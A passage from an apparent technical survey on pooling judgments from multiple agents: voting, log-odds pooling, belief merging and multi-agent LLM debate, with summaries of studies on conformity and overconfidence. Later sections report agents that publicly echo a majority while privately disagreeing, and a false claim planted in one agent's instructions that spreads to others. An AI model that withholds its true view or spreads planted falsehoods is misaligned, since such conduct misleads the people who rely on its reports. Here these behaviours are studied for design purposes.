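Some agents report only answers, so a team may have to count votes. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the conditions under which this works. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Larger groups do better, but only if each agent is right more than half the time.

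| Accuracy of each agent | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

Agents can fail the independence condition even if they don't copy each other or share evidence, because some questions tend to mislead all of them. Suppose each agent is right 95% of the time on two-thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority of three is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 10% of the time on the misleading ones. Overall, it is right 69.7% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. Average accuracy on a benchmark therefore can't show whether voting will help.

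When the agents' accuracies differ, the team should weight each vote by the log-odds of that agent's accuracy. This is the multiplicative rule with an even prior. For example, suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time reports "closed" and two that are right 70% of the time report "open". The first report favors closed by 9 to 1, and the other two together favor open by about 5.4 to 1, so the probability of closed is 62%, even though most of the agents reported open.

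If all agents are equally accurate and independent, the strength of their combined evidence depends only on how accurate they are and how many votes the majority leads by. Easwaran and colleagues point out that ten unanimous agents who are each right 80% of the time therefore provide as much evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 among such agents. But a vote that close would be strong evidence against those assumptions, because about 1,600 of 2,010 independent agents with 80% accuracy should agree.

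### When majority votes contradict one another

Voting on several linked claims can produce answers that can't all be true. Suppose seven agents are investigating a server. If someone installed an update, and installing it always restarts the server, then the server must have restarted. Each agent's answers below are consistent with this rule.

| Agents | Update installed? | Does it restart the server? | Server restarted? |
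|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two agents | Yes | No | No |
| Two agents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 4 to 3 |

The majority's answers break the rule even though no agent's answers do. Dietrich and List use claims with the same structure in their example of a panel of climate experts. They also note that the conditions that lead to averaging when agents report probabilities typically allow only a dictatorship when agents give yes-or-no answers. In a dictatorship, the group copies one agent's answer to every question.

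Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction. If each agent is certain of its answers, the averages are 71%, 71% and 43%, which are compatible. The contradiction appears only when the team rounds them to "yes", "yes" and "no". Less severe rounding can cause similar trouble. Bradley and Wagner proved that if agents can report only multiples of 10%, for example, the same conditions can again leave only dictatorships.

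*Belief merging* is a way of combining yes-or-no reports that keeps the result consistent. In the standard framework, by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, the team first states the constraints that any answer must satisfy. One common method then works as follows:

1. List every combination of answers that satisfies the constraints.
2. For each combination, count the claims on which it differs from each agent's report.
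3. Add up these differences over all agents, and choose the combination with the smallest total.

In the server example, answering "yes" to all three claims matches three agents exactly and differs from each of the other four on two claims, for a total of 8 differences. The next best combinations each have 10. The merged belief is therefore that someone installed the update and the server restarted, which overturns the majority on the claim with the closest vote.

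With only one agent of each type, three combinations tie with a total of 4. The merged result then says only that one of the three is true, and the team needs more evidence to decide which. The framework also requires that the result not depend on how agents word their claims, and that merging compatible reports keeps all of them.

Belief merging guarantees a consistent result, but that result can still be false. The basic method counts every disagreement equally, so an agent that read the server's log has no more influence than one that guessed. The team can give more weight to agents with better track records.

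The team can also settle the basic claims first and derive the rest from them. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops this approach for probabilities. It makes sense if the agents only inferred whether the server restarted. If some of them saw the server running without interruption, that should count against the other two claims. When there are few claims, the team can keep a probability for every consistent combination and multiply in each agent's evidence. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of claims grows, since 20 yes-or-no claims have up to about a million combinations.

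### Tests with language models

Recent experiments confirm that adding the log-odds of language models in full makes the result overconfident. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested 30 pairings of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Both agents answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. Each kept its first answer unless its confidence, which software had calibrated on past questions, rose by more than a set amount. The software then pooled the two confidences by adding their log-odds if the agents agreed, or subtracting the smaller from the larger if they didn't.

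The researchers then used past questions to fit a discount, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies the summed log-odds. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two agreeing agents counted as about 1.3 independent ones, and reports of 90% and 80% combine to 91%, compared with 86% under the geometric mean and 97% under full multiplication.

The discount roughly halved the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error fell from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points when confidence came from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points when the models stated their confidence.

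Shared errors may not explain the whole discount. When the agents disagreed, the formula assumed that one of them was right, but on a four-choice question both can be wrong. Suppose one agent is 60% confident in its answer and the other is 50% confident in a different one. The formula gives the first agent's answer a 60% chance of being right. If the calculation also allows for both being wrong, with errors spread at random, that chance falls to 47%.

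Pooling improved the confidence estimates more than the answers. The pooled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best single agent's confidence. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Pooling the agents' first answers without the exchange was significantly less effective. The main comparisons were with single agents and debate, so they don't show whether discounted multiplication works better than averaging.

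The share of agents that vote for an answer is also a poor measure of confidence. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on five benchmarks with five communication patterns, including one with no communication. The vote share had an average calibration error of 18.0 points, ranging from 11.4 on general-knowledge questions to 25.2 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

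An answer's vote share can understate or overstate how likely the answer is to be right. When agents worked independently on mathematics problems, vote share was too low, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. If three of five agents answer 42 and the others answer 17 and 90, the vote share of 60% understates how likely 42 is to be right. When agents answered in a chain, each passing its answer to the next, vote share was too high on the misconception questions, because the agents had influenced one another.

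Simple corrections fitted to past questions reduced the average error to 7.0 to 8.2 points, but barely changed how well vote share separated right answers from wrong ones. Three methods that relied on the models' reported confidence had average errors of 22.5 to 23.8 points, higher than that of the uncorrected vote share.

### Choosing a rule

| What the team knows | Rule to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
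| The agents are calibrated and have independent evidence | Multiply the odds and remove the shared prior | Overconfidence if the reports share a source |
| The agents judged the same evidence differently | Geometric mean | A veto by a report of 0% |
| The agents' evidence or errors partly overlap | Multiply with a discount fitted to past cases | The discount may not suit a new task |
| Only one report is relevant, but nobody knows which | Average, weighted by the chance that each is the relevant one | Weakening good evidence if several are relevant |
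| There are no past cases to check the agents against | Average, as a fallback | Too little confidence when independent agents agree |
| The agents gave only yes-or-no answers, but their accuracy is known | Vote weighted by log-odds | Questions that mislead most agents |
| The agents gave yes-or-no answers to linked claims | Belief merging under constraints | A consistent answer that is false |

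## Whether discussion between agents improves the answer

A pooling rule combines the agents' beliefs as they stand. The agents could instead read one another's reasoning and revise their beliefs first. This takes more computation, so it is worthwhile only if it gives a better answer than voting on their first answers or combining them with a formula.

### The standard debate procedure

In *multi-agent debate*, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. Most later work builds on the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023):

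1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Software shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
4. The agents usually agree by the end. If they don't, most versions take the majority answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The other guessed the number of rubies and got a total of 225. After reading the first agent's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

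With three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic to 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote of three. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and the single agent 77.0%. Some groups reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one, which is impossible with a vote. However, a vote among more agents would have been a fairer comparison, because each agent in a debate answered more than once, while the vote used one answer from each.

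### The case that voting does most of the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents. They compared five agents' vote before any discussion with their votes after two, three and five rounds. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
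|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of Qwen's average decline came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time before discussion and 67% after five rounds. On medical and common-sense questions, discussion raised Qwen's accuracy by one to three points. With a larger Qwen model, voting and debate scored almost the same on the two benchmarks tested.

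Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It picks its answer at random in proportion to these beliefs. After each round, it adds one to the count of every answer it has just seen, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right and two wrong. Adding these answers to the counts gives 6 and 4, so each agent's belief in the right answer is still 60%. In a particular debate, four agents might be right, which would raise everyone's belief to 70%, or only two might be, which would lower it to 50%. Over many debates, the average stays at 60%.

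Choi and colleagues proved that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, that belief is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Copies of one model that all hear each other meet this condition, so discussion moves their beliefs up or down but does not tend to move them toward the truth.

In line with Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of the five agents in the example is right 68% of the time before discussion. After one round, it is right 67% of the time, because their beliefs have moved closer together, so the agents are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

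The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level in the experiments, as the model predicts. But the model doesn't explain why the accuracy of Qwen's vote on arithmetic fell to 67%, below the 81% that one agent scored alone. Some of those discussions probably made the answer worse, which the next section covers.

The researchers also tried to make discussion favor correct answers. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, each change raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. When software used the answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave, the average after five rounds was 82.9%. Real systems have no answer key, but software can sometimes check an answer directly, for example by running a program's tests, and lock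 it in if it passes.

### When debate can beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved that debate beats the initial vote under different assumptions. In their model, an agent's answer depends on how it interprets the task. Each agent starts with a probability for each interpretation. After seeing everyone's responses, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, based on how probable each response would be under each interpretation.

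For example, suppose three agents consider two interpretations that are equally likely beforehand. Two agents give the wrong answer with vague reasons, and each response is twice as probable under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. The third gives a careful proof that is ten times as probable under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. A vote would choose the wrong answer by two to one. An agent that reads all three responses and weighs them correctly gets odds of 10/(2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1, in favour of the right interpretation.

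The proof relies on several assumptions:

- At least one of the first responses is more probable under the right interpretation than under any other.
- Agents answer correctly more often under the right interpretation.
- The task itself is more probable under the right interpretation, and no agent rules that interpretation out at the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.

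One good response may still not be enough to persuade the group. If four agents in the example, rather than two, gave vague wrong answers, the odds for the right interpretation would be 10 to 16, so a reader would favour the wrong one.

The two theories are compatible, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer adds one to a count, however good the reasoning behind it. In Hu and colleagues' model, a strong argument counts for more than a weak one, and at least one agent starts with a good argument. Whether debate helps therefore depends largely on whether some agent starts with a good argument and whether the others can recognise it.

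Agents' answers are hard to keep independent after the first round, because agents may repeat what they have read from each other. Counting those repetitions as new evidence is the double counting described earlier. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model and concludes that repeated answers quickly dominate a debate. Agents can correct one another when their views vary, but discussion can also entrench a misconception they share.

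Hu and colleagues got mixed results when they tested 22 combinations of model and benchmark, with seven copies of the model debating for up to ten rounds. Debate did better than the vote in 15 combinations, tied in one and did worse in six. Most of the gains were smaller than the margin of error. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the proof implies a gain whenever its assumptions hold, those assumptions probably failed in some of these tests.

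### A controlled test with logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each agent first answered privately for all the players. The agents then discussed one player at a time and revised their answers after each discussion. The majority's choice for each player became the final answer, and a separate model broke ties.

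Discussion helped far more here than in Choi and colleagues' tests. The first vote was correct on 17.3% of four-player puzzles and the vote after discussion on 69.3%. With eight players, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Individual agents' accuracy on the four-player puzzles also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1%, so it was not a martingale.

One likely reason for the gain is that an agent can check an argument about a logic puzzle once another agent has stated it. But the procedure also made agents work through each puzzle again, player by player. None of the comparisons had agents do this without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from the extra work.

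The researchers varied six factors: the number of agents, the mix of models, the number of players in the puzzle, the order in which agents discussed the players, whether the agents went through the puzzle once or twice, and whether they saw each other's stated confidence. The strength of the models mattered most. Mixing different strong models gave a further modest gain, while changing the procedure barely helped teams of weak models.

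In a statistical analysis of 745 puzzle attempts, teams whose first answers were 10 points more accurate finished about 6 points more accurate. Larger teams also did better. Seeing each other's confidence, going through the puzzle twice and changing the order had no significant effect. Teams that began without a clear majority finished 8.5 points more accurate than otherwise similar teams, so early disagreement may be a sign that discussion is worthwhile.

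Discussion was much better at keeping a right majority than at correcting a wrong one. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%.

### Agents that argue without changing their answers

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied newer models on 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers. On each turn, software instructed the speaker to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone.

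Tone strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed, but they rarely changed their answers. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In two-agent debates that mixed all three tones, agents changed their chosen option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the mix of models. When debates with three agents are included, 92.2% to 96.6% of agents' final choices matched their first.

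When Qian privately told one agent to oppose the other, the other changed its option in 7.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4% in ordinary debates. A heated transcript is therefore poor evidence that agents have reconsidered. Agents were much more likely to switch when they openly accepted a peer's objection. Among the GPT-5.6 models, agents that reported strong agreement with an objection changed their option every time, though there were only 35 such turns.

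The study used opinion questions, which have no right answer, so an agent that keeps its view isn't making a mistake, and the results don't show whether debate improves accuracy. Qian suggests that the agents rarely changed their views because they had the same prompt and similar knowledge, so a peer's argument seldom contained anything new. In one case where an agent did switch, its peer had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the question. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information, tools or surroundings, but didn't test this.

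### When agents have different evidence

The experiments so far gave every agent in a group the same facts. They measure how well agents pool their reasoning but provide little evidence of how well they pool information. Chu and Shen point out that when the evidence is divided, agents need some exchange to share information. A vote without exchange can't solve a hidden profile, although free discussion often fails too.

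*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes InfoDelphi, a system that deliberately gives its three agents different evidence. The agents forecast the answers to 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, each with up to 30 documents. All three received the most relevant half of the documents, and software divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent read 15 shared documents and 5 that no other agent had. Each agent gave a probability with reasons, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

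With GPT-5.4-mini, InfoDelphi answered 77.9% of questions correctly, 4 to 8 percentage points more than the strongest single agents and ordinary debates that used the same collection of documents. Its average squared error was 12% to 18% lower. Most of the gain disappeared when every agent read the same documents, or when the agents didn't share their reasons.

Dividing the documents helps because the agents then share fewer mistakes. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, agents with identical evidence have perfectly correlated errors. If half of the evidence is private and both halves are equally noisy, the correlation falls to 0.5. Three forecasts are then equivalent to 3/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or 1.5, independent ones instead of 1, by the earlier formula for correlated reports. The model assumes that errors from different private documents are unrelated, which may not be true of news articles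 about one event.

Agents can gain information from one another by exchanging only numbers, as Alice and Bob did in the chained parity task. Li and colleagues' claim that they can't is therefore too strong, but their experiment does suggest that language models learn more from reasons than from numbers alone.

*Social-learning models* describe agents that keep receiving new private evidence while they talk. Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested one with two steps in each round:

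1. Each agent updates its own belief on a new private observation by Bayes' rule.
2. Each agent replaces its belief with a weighted geometric mean of its own belief and those of its neighbours, the agents it hears from.

Suppose two agents start with even odds on whether a door is open. In each round, the first gets a new, independent reading that favours open by 4 to 1, the second gets nothing useful, and both then adopt the geometric mean of their odds. After the first round, the mean of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1 is 2 to 1, so both agents put the chance that the door is open at 67%. In the second round, the new reading moves the first agent to 8 to 1 while the second stays at 2 to 1, so they both end at 4 to 1, or 80%. The second agent has learned about the door without seeing it. But a single reasoner with both readings would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, so agents who combine their odds this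 way become confident slowly.

In the standard version of this model, every agent eventually becomes certain of the truth if the following conditions hold. Information must be able to travel between any two agents, and at least one agent must keep some weight on its own belief. For each false possibility, some agent must receive evidence that distinguishes it from the truth. No single observation can be decisive, and every agent must start by giving every possibility a probability above zero. The truth must also stay the same, but the state of a loading door may change.

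Firsova and colleagues tested the model on networks of 12 and 23 agents running gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private descriptive tag, such as "crime", updated its probabilities, and then revised them after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. The larger network also received some misleading tags. In both networks, the agents' beliefs closely followed the model's predictions and settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

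The experiment shows that language-model agents can combine evidence divided among them when they exchange probabilities in a fixed procedure. The test was favourable because each tag was a clue by itself and new clues kept arriving. The experiment didn't include a comparison between the network and one agent that had all the tags, so it doesn't show how much evidence was lost in the exchange.

### Running a discussion

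Agents should write down their answers, evidence and confidence before they read anyone else's. The team then has independent reports to pool and a first vote to compare with the result of the discussion. Software can share short private facts at this stage, and the team can then check whether the agents still disagree.

Discussion may not be necessary for every question. In Yoa and colleagues' system, a lead agent answers first and stops if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer show enough confidence. Otherwise it consults one agent at a time, starting with a critic, and stops once it is confident. This used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. On their assumptions, the gain in accuracy is at least

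(chance that the leader is uncertain) × (chance that a consulted agent has the right reasoning) × (improvement from hearing it)

If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points, assuming, among other things, that consulting agents without the right reasoning does no harm on average. A confidence check can also miss cases where another agent has a vital fact. In the evacuation task, for example, a leader that knows nothing about the river or the dam may be quite confident in the bridge.

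There is little reason to plan a long debate. Choi and colleagues found that two rounds did better on average than five, and Wu and colleagues found that a second pass made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues stopped once the distribution of agents' accuracy had barely changed for two rounds in a row. This usually happened after four to seven rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after ten. Applying this rule requires knowing the right answers, so a designer can use it on past questions to choose a number of rounds, but not to stop a live debate. A live team can stop when a round brings no new fact, no new checkable argument and no change of answer.

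The designer also has to decide who reads whose messages. If five agents all read each other's messages, each round involves 20 readings. Choi and colleagues found that letting each agent read only some of the others worked about as well. When one central agent merged the responses, average accuracy was about 8 points lower for both models after two rounds. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents read a summary of the previous round and give a probability for every option. This keeps messages short and makes changes in belief easy to track, but the summary must not leave out private facts.

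Du and colleagues found that agents tended to be agreeable, and that prompting them to rely more on their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers.

Before adopting a discussion procedure, a designer can compare three procedures on past questions: a vote on the agents' first answers, a vote after discussion, and a vote after the same agents have reconsidered alone for as many rounds. If discussion does no better than reconsidering alone, the agents gain nothing from each other. Debate won't improve on the estimate of a 69% chance that the loading door is open unless an agent finds an error in the evidence or looks at the door again.

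## How correct agents are overruled

Discussion can also make a team lose a right answer. Suppose A's camera correctly shows that the loading door is open, but B and C both report that it is closed. If B states its old reading very confidently, the team may trust it over A's evidence. A may give up its answer because two other agents disagree. Or the team may compromise, for instance on an even chance that the door is open, although A has the best evidence. Excessive confidence, pressure of numbers and compromise need different remedies. Telling agents to hold firm, for example, may protect a correct minority but also make it harder for an expert to persuade the others.

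### Excessive confidence

Suppose two agents each give the truth a probability of 70%, while a third is 99% sure of the opposite. The first two reports together favour the truth by about 5.4 to 1, and the third counts against it by 99 to 1. The multiplicative rule then gives the truth a probability of only about 5%. This result would be correct if the agents were all calibrated and had independent evidence. But suppose the third agent's claims at 99% confidence are true only 75% of the time. Its report should then count against the truth by only 3 to 1, which raises the pooled probability to about 64%.

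| Rule | Probability of the truth, as reported | After correcting the third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 55% |
| Geometric mean | 28% | 55% |
| Multiplicative rule | 5% | 64% |

A plain vote would have given the right answer from the start, but it would also overrule a third agent that really was right 99% of the time. Records of past claims can show whether an agent's confidence is justified. In 20 claims made at 99% confidence, a calibrated agent would usually make no mistakes, while the overconfident third agent here would make about five.

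Confidence can also mislead an agent that reads arguments instead of pooling numbers. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that invite common misconceptions. One agent calmly explained the right answer, while another forcefully defended a false one without expressing doubt. A judge running the same model then chose between them and rated its confidence. Judges sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

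The main measure is an error rate that weights each of the judge's choices by the judge's confidence in it. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and right on seven, with a confidence of 0.6. Its error rate is 30%, but its weighted error rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 4.2), or 39%. Most models had their lowest weighted error rates when the arguments were limited to about 90 to 120 words. However, because the forceful agent was always wrong and the calm one always right, there were no calm falsehoods for comparison, and the test can't show how many mistakes came from the tone and how many from the judge already believing the misconception.

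More recent tests suggest that a wrong answer can override a correct one even when no agent argues forcefully for it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave a receiving agent enough evidence to answer a question or write a database query, along with another agent's ordinary draft answer. The five receiving models included DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5. On 2,667 items that the receivers could solve from the evidence alone, they answered wrongly 11.1% of the time after reading the draft. The highest rate for any model on any benchmark was 32%. Many of the drafts were right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must have been higher than 11.1%.

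In 77 of 82 such cases the researchers examined, the receiver adopted the other agent's specific mistake. Agents lost far fewer right answers when they made a second attempt without seeing a draft. On the database task, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 after seeing the draft and only 2 after the same number of attempts without it.

Agents' stated confidence becomes less informative as a discussion goes on. In the experiments in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), it rose by about 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, but by only 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. A team that weights agents' answers by confidence should therefore use the confidence they stated before the discussion, adjusted for their track records.

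### Pressure of numbers

A *correct-to-wrong change* happens when an agent gives up a right answer for a wrong one after hearing from others. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) counted these changes in groups of three agents, each running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of these models and Mistral the weakest. The groups debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions. The table shows how often the majority was right before and after debate in five of the ten groups.

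| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

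Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons across ten groups and three subjects, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but some of the losses in groups with weaker models exceed it. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence. But an agent that is alone in being right is often facing a hard question and may have guessed, which could explain some of the pattern. The pattern does fit an earlier finding by Estornell and Liu (2024), described by Wynn and colleagues, of a "tyranny of the majority" in which agents in the minority tend to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it is right. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, groups also seldom recovered from a wrong majority.

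Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. Changes from correct to wrong answers didn't fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded correct answers.

A group of agents can come to agree with almost no change in accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces that could be followed throughout, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy moved by less than one point. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved towards the majority they had seen 96.3% of the time. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented in two-thirds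 of the cases the panel got wrong. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so the votes no longer gave any sign that it might be wrong.

Asking the judges to look again, without showing them any other verdicts, produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. A team therefore needs to save its agents' first votes even if they only reconsider alone. The study dropped more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because some judges' replies were unreadable. The dropped pieces were more often close calls, so the results may not hold for the most disputed cases.

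In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with reconsidering alone, using three copies each of three small models. Debate was at most slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the agents had reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The researchers estimated that three agents in a long debate were worth close to one independent opinion.

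### When agents keep their dissent to themselves

An agent may privately keep the right answer but publicly repeat the majority's. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe when a correct minority can survive this. Suppose nearly every agent is wrong. Their model has three quantities:

- *c* is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
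- *a* is the chance that an agent who does so also adopts that answer in private.
- *γ* is the net rate at which openly stated disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

In each round, the share of agents who privately hold the right answer is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The term ca is the loss from agents who conform and come to believe what they said. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from agents who speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means that c must be below

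c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the critical value c* is 37.5%. The correct minority grows by 14% a round if agents hide their disagreement 20% of the time, but shrinks by 10% a round if they hide it 50% of the time. The calculation applies when agents see several others' answers and follow the local majority, and only while the minority is small.

The estimates of these quantities for nine language models come from asking each agent for a public answer and, separately, for one that nobody else would see. On hidden profiles, including HiddenBench, discussion helped less as agents' rate of hiding disagreement rose relative to the critical value. The same pattern appeared on a medical benchmark, but there was no clear relationship on a test of multi-step questions. The private answer may also not reflect what the model actually believes, since it is just another response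 to a differently worded request.

Forcing agents always to repeat the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to repeat it helped only GPT-4o-mini among the four models tested, because the other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private. Their problem was that they had privately adopted the majority's answer too. Models that reason before answering were especially prone to this, and tended to share only the evidence for their own answer. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful, although it may make an agent worse at working alone.

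### How false beliefs persist and spread

An agent can keep a false belief after the conversation that produced it has ended. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a group in which all the other agents supported the same false answer. In some groups, these other agents had assigned roles. One proposed the false answer, others added invented details or posed as an expert, and one voiced doubts before agreeing.

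GPT-5 gave up 27.4% of its right answers in groups without roles and 31.0% in groups with roles. Claude 4 Sonnet gave up 15.5% and 35.2%. To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers later gave each model only a summary of the conversation and asked again. When the summary came from a group without roles, GPT-5 got only 3.0% of its originally right answers wrong, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still got 49.4% wrong, down from 53.3%. An agent that stores conclusions in memory may therefore carry a group's mistake into its next task.

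The delayed results for groups with roles are harder to trust. GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong working alone and reportedly lost only 1.7% of its right answers. That would put its error rate at about 19% at most, but the study reports 39.3%.

A false belief can also spread from a single agent. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted a false technical claim in one agent's instructions and measured the share of later responses from other agents that endorsed or relied on it. This share was 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 40.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and more plausible falsehoods spread further.

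The same study found that true information can disappear when one agent merges the work of several others. In one example, a configuration agent specifies a verified software image, a security agent names a different one, and the agent that combines their work leaves out the verified image, although the final file looks complete. To measure such losses, the researchers tracked marked pieces of text from agent to agent. In teams that merged several agents' work, each handover lost the text 1.6 to 5 times as often as in a simple chain. This measures whether information survives, not whether the final answer is right, but a correct minority report can be lost in the same way.

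### Compromise with an expert

A team can know who its expert is and still dilute that expert's answer. Suppose a team is ranking 15 items, and its expert correctly puts one of them 13th while everyone else puts it 5th. If the team averages their positions, the error grows with the size of the team:

| Team size | Averaged position | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9th | 4 places |
| 4 | 7th | 6 places |
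| 8 | 6th | 7 places |

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, observed this tendency in teams of four agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent received the official experts' reasoning. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82% more when they did. According to earlier studies cited in the paper, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

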